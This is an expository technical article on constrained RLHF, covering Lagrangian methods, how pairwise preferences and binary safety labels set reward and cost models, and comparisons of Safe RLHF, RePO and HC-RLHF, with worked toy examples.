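# Combining binary safety labels with pairwise preferences in constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback

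## Constrained decision problems and the two kinds of feedback

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the scores from people's judgements, for tasks such as driving where nobody can write a good scoring rule by hand. Suppose a program drives a car in a simulator and an evaluator watches recordings of two runs. She picks the run that made better progress towards the destination, then marks each run as safe or unsafe. Her preference doesn't determine the safety labels, because the run she picked may include a reckless overtake, and the two runs may both be safe or both unsafe. Constrained RLHF uses both kinds of judgement to train the agent to make as much progress as possible within a limit on harm.

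*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives a practical reason to ask about safety separately. In driving, success is easy to measure by travel time, but a measure of harm would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and the behaviour of surrounding cars and pedestrians. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) adds that even a measurable quantity such as time outside the lane doesn't determine whether the driving is safe, because swerving round a pothole at low speed is fine, while the same swerve at high speed on a clear road is not. A person watching the recording can usually tell which swerve is safe.

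A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, and a *segment* is a contiguous part of a trajectory. A *pairwise preference* is a judgement that one of two behaviours is better at the task, leaving safety aside. A *binary safety label* is a yes-or-no judgement of whether a single response, segment or trajectory is safe. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) write the combined data as entries $(\sigma^+, y^+, \sigma^-, y^-)$, where the evaluator preferred segment $\sigma^+$ to segment $\sigma^-$ and each $y$ is $+1$ for safe or $-1$ for unsafe. The preferred segment can be labelled unsafe.

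### A budget for harm

The standard model of the problem is the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It collects a *reward* $r(s,a)$, which measures task success, and incurs a *cost* $c(s,a)$, which measures harm. The next state then follows at random, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost (usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks the weight of later steps). The problem is then

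$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b,$$

where $b$ is the *cost budget*, the largest cost that the constraint allows. There can be several costs, each with its own budget; one is enough here.

In a toy example with invented numbers, the driver has three ways of making a trip and a cost budget of 2. The evaluator marks a behaviour unsafe if its cost exceeds the budget.

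| Behaviour | Reward | Cost | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (fast, cuts in) | 10 | 4 | unsafe |
| B (steady) | 6 | 1 | safe |
| C (crawls) | 1 | 0 | safe |

Always playing A exceeds the budget, and always playing B uses only half of it. But a policy may randomise, and the constraint limits only the expected cost. If the driver plays A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the expected cost is $4p + (1-p) = 1 + 3p$, which reaches 2 at $p = 1/3$. The expected reward is then $\tfrac13 \cdot 10 + \tfrac23 \cdot 6 = 7.33$. Mixing A with C does worse, because the budget allows A half the time, for a reward of 5.5. So the best policy plays A one third of the time and B two thirds. This mixture of two behaviours is an instance of a more general result. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves in a very general setting that, under suitable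 conditions, some optimal policy for a problem with $N$ constraints is a mixture of $N+1$ simpler ones.

### The multiplier

Most algorithms don't solve for the mixture directly. They move the constraint into the objective with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the *Lagrange multiplier*:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \big[ -J_r(\pi) + \lambda \,( J_c(\pi) - b ) \big].$$

The inner maximum for a fixed policy shows why this is the same problem. If the policy is over budget, the bracket grows without bound as $\lambda$ grows, so that policy can't be the minimiser. If it is within budget, the best $\lambda$ makes the second term zero, leaving only the reward.

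In practice one wants to swap the order by fixing $\lambda$, finding the best policy at that weight, and then adjusting $\lambda$. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the swap leaves the optimal value unchanged if some policy satisfies the constraint with slack (Slater's condition). The condition holds here because behaviour B has one unit of slack.

For a fixed $\lambda$, the agent maximizes the score $r - \lambda c$ with no constraint. A scores $10 - 4\lambda$, B scores $6 - \lambda$ and C scores 1. A scores highest while $\lambda$ is below $4/3$, B from there up to 5, and C beyond that. The optimal multiplier is $4/3$, where A and B tie at $4.67$. Adding back $\lambda b = 2.67$ gives 7.33 again, so there is no duality gap. The multiplier also measures how much reward a larger budget allows, so raising the budget from 2 to 3 would increase the achievable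 reward by $4/3$.

One can bound $\lambda$ in advance. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) uses the known result that $\lambda$ is at most the reward lost by switching to a policy with slack, divided by that slack. With B as that policy, the bound is $(7.33 - 6)/1 = 4/3$, which equals $\lambda$ in this case.

How does an algorithm find the price? The usual rule, which *CSPO* (2026) states in this form, is

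$$\lambda_{k+1} = \big[ \lambda_k + \eta \,( J_c(\pi_k) - b ) \big]_+ ,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The weight rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. (Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, update the logarithm of $\lambda$ instead, which keeps it positive.) Methods that alternate this step with an improvement of the policy on reward minus weighted cost go by the name of *Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning*.

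Suppose we run the rule on the toy case with $\eta = 0.5$, starting from $\lambda = 0$ and always playing the behaviour that scores best at the current $\lambda$. The driver plays A twice, going over budget by 2 each time, which raises $\lambda$ to 1 and then to 2. B now scores best, and two rounds of B, each one unit under budget, lower $\lambda$ to 1.5 and then to 1. A then scores best again, and the sequence A, B, B repeats forever. Over each cycle the average cost is exactly 2 and the average reward is 7.33, but the algorithm never holds a policy that mixes A and B. Its policy is always either A, which is over budget, or B, which gives up reward.

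At $\lambda = 4/3$, A, B and every mixture of the two have the same score, so knowing the right multiplier doesn't tell you the right policy. Such ties occur in other problems too. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe one in which every policy has the same score at the optimal multipliers. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another place. They prove that, under mild assumptions, if the agent keeps acting while the multipliers are updated, its long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability one and its reward is near the optimum. They also show that one can't, in general, stop at some iteration and keep the current policy, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train a model and then deploy it.

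A second practical problem is that the Lagrange multiplier update overshoots and oscillates, and each overshoot means that the agent violates the constraint during training. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe the update as what control engineers call integral control, where the correction depends on accumulated past error. They add terms that respond to the current error and its rate of change. Reducing the oscillation is still the stated aim of *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026).

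### Comparisons fix differences and leave the zero point open

All of this took the rewards and costs as given. With human feedback nobody observes them, and the algorithm has to work back from judgements to numbers. For comparisons, the usual bridge is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that each item has a score and that the probability of preferring one item to another is the logistic function of the difference:

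$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big( r(y_1) - r(y_2) \big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

In the toy case, an evaluator who judges progress would pick A over B with probability $\sigma(4) \approx 0.98$ and B over C with probability $\sigma(5) \approx 0.99$. One fits the scores to many such choices by maximum likelihood.

The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves each probability unchanged. If comparisons are always between two responses to the same prompt $x$, even adding a different amount $f(x)$ for each prompt has no effect. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by such an $f(x)$, and show that equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. The missing zero point is therefore harmless for plain reward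 maximisation, which depends only on how responses compare with each other.

A budget changes that, because comparisons determine only the differences between costs. Suppose the evaluator also compares runs for harm, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With unlimited data, we could learn that A is 3 units more harmful than B, and B is 1 unit more harmful than C. The costs could then be 4, 1 and 0, which puts only A over the budget of 2. They could also be 7, 4 and 3, which puts every behaviour over the budget, or 1, −2 and −3, which puts every behaviour within it. Negative costs are possible because nothing keeps a score learned from comparisons above zero. More comparisons would not help, because all three sets of costs imply the same choice probabilities. Preferences about progress, which are cheap to collect, carry no information about harm at all.

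A safety label supplies what is missing. The trick, which Dai and colleagues use when they train their cost model, is to read the label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Give that response a score of zero and the Bradley–Terry model yields

$$P(y \text{ is unsafe}) = \sigma\big( C(y) \big),$$

where $C(y)$ is now the cost measured from the limit, so that positive means over. In the toy case $C$ is $+2$ for A, $-1$ for B and $-2$ for C. Liu and colleagues make the same move for whole trajectories: they posit a virtual trajectory on the edge of the constraint and let evaluators judge each real one against it.

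How precisely the labels fix the zero point depends on the noise in evaluators' judgments. If evaluators never err, the labels on A and B show only that the boundary lies somewhere in the 3-unit gap between them. If their errors follow the logistic curve, the frequency of "unsafe" verdicts gives a run's distance to the limit, and a run that splits the evaluators evenly is right on it. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, which is a strong assumption about how annotators err.

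### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

If the cost of A rises from 4 to 40, its label is still "unsafe" and every other label stays the same. But the best policy under the expected-cost constraint can then choose A on only one trip in 39, and the expected reward drops from 7.33 to about 6.10. If the cost were 2.1 instead, the policy could choose A on 91% of trips, for an expected reward of 9.64. An algorithm that receives a single error-free label per behaviour can't distinguish these three cases.

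People who build safety datasets for language models have run into the same limit. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) adds three severity levels to its annotations. Minor harm is recoverable without outside help, moderate harm calls for government or professional intervention, and severe harm is widespread and lasting. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades unsafe answers on a four-level scale that combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. Models trained with the paper's new method gave fewer unsafe answers, and the scale showed that those answers were also milder, which a simple count would have missed.

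The other gap is timing, because an "unsafe" label on a whole run indicates that something went wrong but not when. Low and colleagues explain how labels on partial runs narrow this down. If the first 20 steps are labeled "safe" and the first 40 "unsafe", the first violation came somewhere between steps 21 and 40, but the labels don't locate it more precisely. (This assumes that a violation can't be undone, which holds for a running total of costs that are never negative.) An agent that learns step by step needs some way to estimate how much each step contributed to the violation, and both Low and colleagues and Chirra and colleagues learn per-step signals from such labels.

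The meaning of an "unsafe" label also depends on what the evaluator was asked. In the toy case, and in the benchmarks of Low and colleagues, it means that the total cost exceeded the limit. Chirra and colleagues instead ask their evaluator to mark a segment unsafe if the agent ever enters an unsafe state, because they expect people to apply that rule more consistently. Under their rule, B would also be unsafe because it has a cost of 1, even though it is well within budget. The budget then has to come from a source other than the labels, and they assume that it is known.

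### Log-probability ratios as implied rewards

RLHF rarely maximises reward alone. A learned reward is reliable only near the data behind it, so the objective includes a penalty for leaving the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy from which training starts:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[ r(x,y) \big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi(y|x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

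$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \, \exp\!\Big( \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \Big).$$

The optimal policy takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by an exponential in the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. For a language model $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by reading the equation backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

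$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing else. One can then train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training and $\rho_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the *log-probability ratio* of a response. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ the loss is

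$$-\log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\, \rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l) \,] \big).$$

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The log-probability ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, acts as an implied reward.

In the toy case, if the reference policy chooses A, B and C with equal probability and $\beta = 2$, the optimal policy chooses A 87% of the time, B 12% and C 1%. The implied rewards are 1.92, −2.08 and −7.08. The gaps of 4 and 5 are correct, but the zero point has shifted by $\beta \log Z = 8.08$. DPO therefore also leaves the zero point undetermined, which doesn't matter for its own purpose. But the policy's expected cost is 3.6, which exceeds the budget of 2, and this violation can't be detected from the DPO loss.

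The closed form still works with $r - \lambda c$ in place of $r$. The penalty also breaks the tie that made the multiplier cycle, so each $\lambda$ has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly with $\lambda$. With the same reference policy and $\beta$, the policy meets the budget exactly at $\lambda \approx 1.59$, where the driver plays A 37% of the time, B 54% and C 10%. The reward is 6.97, slightly below the 7.33 achievable without the penalty.

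### One response or many steps

A chatbot's answer is a single decision, in that the evaluator judges the whole response to a prompt. Dai and colleagues treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as a step in training, but the learned reward and cost are zero until the last token. The driver makes a sequence of decisions, and a bad lane choice now determines which states come up a minute later. Gong and colleagues argue that methods built for language models have trouble in this setting. Errors in a learned reward or cost accumulate over a long run, and the algorithm that optimises against them adds errors of its own. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since people also hold conversations with chatbots, and Liu and colleagues model the interaction as open-ended for that reason.

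The DPO identity survives the move to many steps with one change. For a single action in a single state, Gong and colleagues use

$$\alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} = A^*(s,a),$$

where $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$ and $A^*$ is the *advantage*: how much better this action is than what the optimal policy can expect from this state overall. (In the one-shot case $\beta \log Z(x)$ is precisely the value of the prompt, so the implied reward there was an advantage all along.) Adding up log-probability ratios along a segment therefore grades the decisions in it and not the total reward it collected. For preferences this may even be an improvement, if people do judge by the quality of the choices. For safety it is less obviously what one wants. A segment that opens with the car already skidding may well earn an "unsafe" even if every action in it was the best one available.

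### A limit on the average and a limit on every trajectory

The best policy in the toy case satisfies its constraint exactly, and one in three of its trips is unsafe. Keeping every trip within budget would require ruling out A altogether and playing B, for a reward of 6.

Dai and colleagues start from the strict version, in which every response to every prompt must have a cost of at most zero. They then relax it to an expectation, since reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee a limit on every possible response, and add an adjustable margin to the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that this relaxation lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones, which they call "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5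 and the model passes. To test for this in practice, they took a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint left the number of unsafe answers high. Training with a penalty on $\max(C, 0)$, which ignores how far below zero a cost falls, reduced it.

In the toy case, such a penalty is positive for A, which exceeds the limit by 2 units, and zero for B, so always choosing B is optimal once the weight passes 2. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also rectifies, but applies the maximum after averaging, so the one-third mixture would incur no penalty. It argues that per-response limits lead to brittle optimisation against the worst case. That concern is reasonable when the cost comes from a learned model, because the worst case may be that model's largest mistake. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026)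 takes an intermediate approach, constraining the whole distribution of costs relative to that of a reference policy.

For controllers, the clearest evidence comes from *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022). Its method lets the policy observe how much of the budget remains and replaces the normal objective with a large penalty once the budget runs out. The paper compares this method with Lagrangian methods on a pendulum swing-up task, using *normalised cost*, the total cost divided by the budget, so any value up to 1 counts as safe. Some trajectories of the Lagrangian policies exceeded 1, but none from the Sauté RL policies did. On a double pendulum, policies trained under the average constraint put the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others, so the average met the constraint while individual runs varied widely. On a harder navigation task, however,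 a few Sauté RL runs still went over the limit, and the method's average task performance was below that of the Lagrangian baseline.

Binary labels fit neither limit exactly. They can be used to estimate directly the share of runs that are safe, and Low and colleagues constrain that share, typically to at least 90%. In the toy case, this constraint allows a policy to choose A on one trip in ten, for a reward of 6.4 and an average cost of 1.3. If A had a cost of 40, the same policy would still satisfy the constraint, even though its average cost would be 4.9 against a budget of 2.

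## Safe RLHF: separate reward and cost models

Safe RLHF, published in 2023 by Dai and colleagues at Peking University, claims to be the first method to combine RLHF with a cost budget. Earlier pipelines mostly trained one reward model on one overall preference, so annotators who had to choose between a thorough answer and a safe one made the trade-off themselves, and they made it differently. Safe RLHF fits a reward model to helpfulness and a separate cost model to harm, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to set the trade-off during training.

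### What the annotators judge

The annotation scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a sister project by much the same group. It has two stages. In the first, an annotator reads a question and its answer together and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. The annotator labels the pair "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. Because the label applies to the whole pair, a hostile question with a responsible answer can still be safe.

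The annotator then sees several answers to the same question, with their safety labels, and ranks them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The complete, well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, and the refusal that mentions the legal consequences ranks higher for harmlessness.

Safe RLHF requires a harm ranking in addition to the pairwise preferences and binary safety labels described in the previous section. This ranking partly repeats the labels, because the BeaverTails rules require every safe answer to rank as less harmful than every unsafe one. It adds information only when both answers in a pair have the same label.

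BeaverTails holds 333,963 yes-or-no safety labels on 99,734 question–answer pairs, with about 55% of the labels "unsafe". It also has 361,903 ranked pairs for each of two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. The questions come largely from red-teaming, in which people write prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Annotators agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels, but on only 62.39% of the helpfulness rankings and 60.91% of the harmlessness rankings. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time on each, so the safety labels are by far the most reliable of the three.

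Dai and colleagues measured higher agreement when annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53%) than when they gave one overall preference (61.65%). Their quality checks also approved at least 90% of the separate annotations and fewer than 80% of the combined ones. These results give some support for splitting the judgement, but the BeaverTails rankings were also split and their agreement was close to 61.65%. The group released its training data, which later papers call PKU-SafeRLHF (the dataset with the three severity levels).

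### The cost model's loss

The reward model is a standard Bradley–Terry model fit to the helpfulness rankings. The cost model also learns from the safety labels, through the imagined response $y_0$ on the safe/unsafe boundary. As before, an "unsafe" label has probability $\sigma(C(y))$, so a "safe" one has probability $\sigma(-C(y))$. If $s(y)$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one (the opposite of Gong and colleagues' convention), the probability of either label is $\sigma(s(y)\,C(y))$.

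Each annotated pair thus supplies three comparisons: the more harmful response $y_w$ against the less harmful $y_l$, and each of them against $y_0$. Adding up the negative log-likelihoods gives the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big).$$

Nobody has to write $y_0$ down, because only its score enters the formula.

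In a constructed pair, the cost model gives a harmful response a score of $+2$ and a harmless one $-1$. The table shows the three terms for these scores and for both scores raised or lowered by 5.

| Scores (harmful, harmless) | Ranking term | Label, harmful | Label, harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +2, −1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| +7, +4 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 4.02 | 4.07 |
| −3, −6 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.00 | 3.10 |

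The ranking term is the same in every row, since the gap is always 3. Only the label terms react to the shift, and they penalise it in either direction, so the labels fix the zero point. (The best shift here is in fact −0.5, which puts the two scores at equal distances from zero.)

The rest of the method depends on the fitted zero point to separate safe from unsafe responses, but it did so less accurately in later rounds of training. On test data from the first round, the sign of the cost matched the human label 95.62% of the time. In the second and third rounds, which added harder prompts, it matched about 85% of the time.

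### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues relax their limit on every response because training works from samples, and a sample can estimate an average but can't certify the responses that it doesn't contain. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise calls the strict version hard to solve with neural networks. The relaxed constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0,$$

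with a margin $d$ that makes up for some of the strictness lost. They set $d$ to 0 in the first round and 3 in the other two, so that the average cost had to fall to −3. Under the cost model's own assumptions, a response with a cost of −3 has a 5% chance of an "unsafe" label.

Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. The policy step uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that restrains how far each update moves the policy. Collecting the terms of the paper's objective, the quantity it pushes up for a response is

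$$\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{1+\lambda} \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops a large multiplier from producing huge updates. The paper also splits the penalty for leaving the reference policy evenly between reward and cost, so the penalty's strength does not depend on $\lambda$.

The multiplier step is gradient ascent in $\ln\lambda$:

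$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\bar C_k + d\big),$$

where $\bar C_k$ is a moving average of recent costs. With the later rounds' settings ($\alpha = 0.04$, $d = 3$), a multiplier of 1 and an average cost of 2, $\ln\lambda$ rises by 0.2 and $\lambda$ goes to 1.22. But the factor $\lambda_k$ cuts the other way after a long compliant spell. If $\lambda$ has sunk to 0.01, the same violation raises it by only 0.2%, so the penalty takes a long time to return.

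### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Safe RLHF started with Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that gives harmful and harmless answers in roughly equal numbers. In each round, the researchers sampled three to six answers per prompt from the current model, collected new annotations, fitted new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the current model with adversarial prompts and added the successful ones to the prompt set.

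Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. Human raters also compared the models' answers directly. In Elo scores computed from these comparisons, Beaver-v3 gained 364 points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness over Alpaca-7B, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons between the two. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

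These are large improvements on both counts, but they can't all be attributed to the constraint, because the data, prompts and scoring models also changed from round to round. The comparison with fixed weights isolates the constraint's effect better. Dai and colleagues trained on $R - \nu C$ with seven constant values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but still did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 compared each model with Alpaca-7B.

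That last result is a bit puzzling. With a penalty for leaving the reference policy, each weight has exactly one best policy, so a constant weight equal to the multiplier's final value should in theory lead to the same policy. Perhaps the right weight lay between the values tried, or the multiplier's path matters when training stops short of the optimum. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, find a constant $\lambda$ by binary search on a small set of prompts, which works because the expected cost of the best policy never rises as $\lambda$ grows. They then leave the language model untouched, sample several answers and keep the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. This came close to methods that fine-tune the model directly, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from finding a good weight, and less from varying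 it during training.

In the other ablation, Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model's scores with the raw outputs of a safety classifier, and harmlessness improved much less. Removing the label terms instead leaves the scores without a meaningful zero, so they can't be compared with the budget and the method reduces to fixed weighting. They conclude that the rankings give the direction in which to improve and the labels determine when the multiplier stops rising.

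*Certifiable Safe RLHF* draws the opposite conclusion and trains its cost model on labels alone. It argues that $k$ answers to a prompt yield $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and give the most harmful of several safe answers a positive cost. This count doesn't match the loss as Dai and colleagues write it, which includes both answers' labels in every comparison. Suppose the safe answer with the highest cost has a positive cost. In a comparison with another safe answer, the ranking term pushes that cost up with a gradient of at most 1/2, while the label term pushes it down with a gradient above 1/2. Comparisons with unsafe answers also push it down. A positive cost therefore can't be optimal, at least if the model can score each answer separately.

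*Certifiable Safe RLHF* shows that Safe RLHF's cost model makes mistakes. For example, the model scored a reply as unsafe for telling a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggesting a locksmith. The paper attributes this error to sensitivity to keywords. Its own cost model, trained only on safety labels, agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. But that model also had a different dataset and a stricter rule, under which anything that might be useful to a malicious person is unsafe, whatever the user intended. It therefore still seems unclear to me whether harm rankings help or hurt a cost model when everything else is equal.

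### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

The main objection to Safe RLHF is the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues identified. Because the limit applies to the average cost, safe answers to some prompts can offset unsafe answers to others. Averaging also means that whether a model meets the limit depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model's answers have a cost of +4 on provocative prompts and −6 on innocuous ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is −1 and the model meets a limit of zero. If two thirds of the prompts are provocative, the average is +0.67 and the same model fails. Dai and colleagues include prompts unrelated to safety in training, so whether a model meets their limit depends partly on how many they include.

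Rectified policy optimisation (RePO), the method of Peng and colleagues, goes back to the limit on every response. Such a limit may leave no policy with slack, in which case the usual duality argument for the multiplier fails. They prove that one can instead minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),0)\big]$$

against the worst $\lambda$. Answers below zero add nothing to the last term, so they can't offset anything.

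In each training batch, the algorithm classifies each answer as safe or unsafe by the sign of its cost. It trains the policy on the helpfulness reward alone for safe answers, and on that reward minus weighted cost for unsafe ones. The weight then increases by a multiple of the batch's average rectified cost, which counts negative costs as zero. The weight therefore never falls, and it is capped to keep it manageable.

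They trained two models and compared them with Safe RLHF:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44% | 24% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% | −0.71 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 42% | 22% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% | −1.20 |
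| | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF row for Llama3.2-3B shows compensation most clearly. The average cost is almost seven units below zero, but 23% of the answers still have a cost above zero. With RePO, that share is 9%, and the answers are no less helpful by the reward model's scores. GPT-4 judged a different set of prompts, so its lower percentages aren't directly comparable with the cost model's, but it ranks the methods in the same order.

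Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as an ablation of the rectification. I think it doesn't fully isolate that change, because RePO also has a weight that can only rise, and its average cost is lower. Some of the gain may come from penalising harm more heavily. A fairer test would tighten Safe RLHF's threshold until the two methods' average costs matched, then compare how many unsafe answers each produced.

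Rectification also has a weakness, because it doesn't penalize an answer with a cost of −0.1, even though the cost model's formula gives that answer a 48% chance of an "unsafe" label. The boundary in Safe RLHF is unreliable enough that some margin would be desirable. However, the average cost in these runs ended up far below zero, so the problem may be mostly theoretical.

### More confidence in the same average

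Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different worry. Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from samples, so a model may pass by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains against a pessimistic version of the constraint,

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C] \le \tau,$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{S}}$ is the standard deviation across sampled responses, $\tau$ the threshold and $K(\delta)$ a factor that grows with the confidence required. It then tests the finished model on prompts held back from training. If an upper confidence bound on the average cost lies within the threshold, the algorithm returns the model, and otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Under the paper's assumptions, the chance of returning a model whose true average exceeds the threshold is at most $\delta$.

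HC-RLHF still limits an average cost. Suppose a model's answers cost −10 on half its prompts and 5 on the other half, with $\delta = 0.1$, $\tau = 0$ and 4,000 test prompts. The mean is −2.5 and the standard deviation 7.5, so the upper bound is $-2.5 + 1.28 \times 7.5/\sqrt{4000} \approx -2.35$. The model passes the safety test although half its answers are unsafe. The training constraint is stricter because HC-RLHF inflates $K$ by design. With its scaling and a batch size of 128 (my choice), $K$ is about 0.5 and the left-hand side of the constraint is about +1.2, above the threshold. Training therefore does discourage the model from offsetting unsafe answers with very safe ones, but this is a side effect that shrinks with larger batches and isn't covered by HC-RLHF's guarantee.

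The threshold has a more basic problem. Chittepu and colleagues drop the label terms from the cost model's loss and fit the model to harm rankings alone, arguing that the extra terms artificially stretch the scores. Without those terms, nothing in the data fixes the zero point, so a guarantee that the average cost is below zero has no definite meaning in terms of safety labels.

HC-RLHF returned no unsafe model in 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$ on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is just enough trials to put the failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence. In single runs on Llama3.2-3B at five thresholds from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and preferred HC-RLHF's on helpfulness by 55 to 30, with 15 ties, and on harmlessness by 46 to 29, with 25 ties. These results suggest that the pessimistic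 constraint trains a better model, but they provide little information about how the remaining harm is spread over prompts.

### Limits on the bad cases, 2026

The limit on average cost is still common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses it unchanged in its language-model experiment, along with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. Several other papers from 2026 try to control the bad cases directly.

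*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* compares the new policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's. Write $Q(q)$ for the cost at quantile $q$, so that $Q(0.9)$ is the cost that 90% of answers stay below. The constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where the weights $w$ determine how much each part of the distribution counts. Because only differences between costs appear, a constant shift in the cost model has no effect, which suits a cost model fitted, like HC-RLHF's, to rankings alone.

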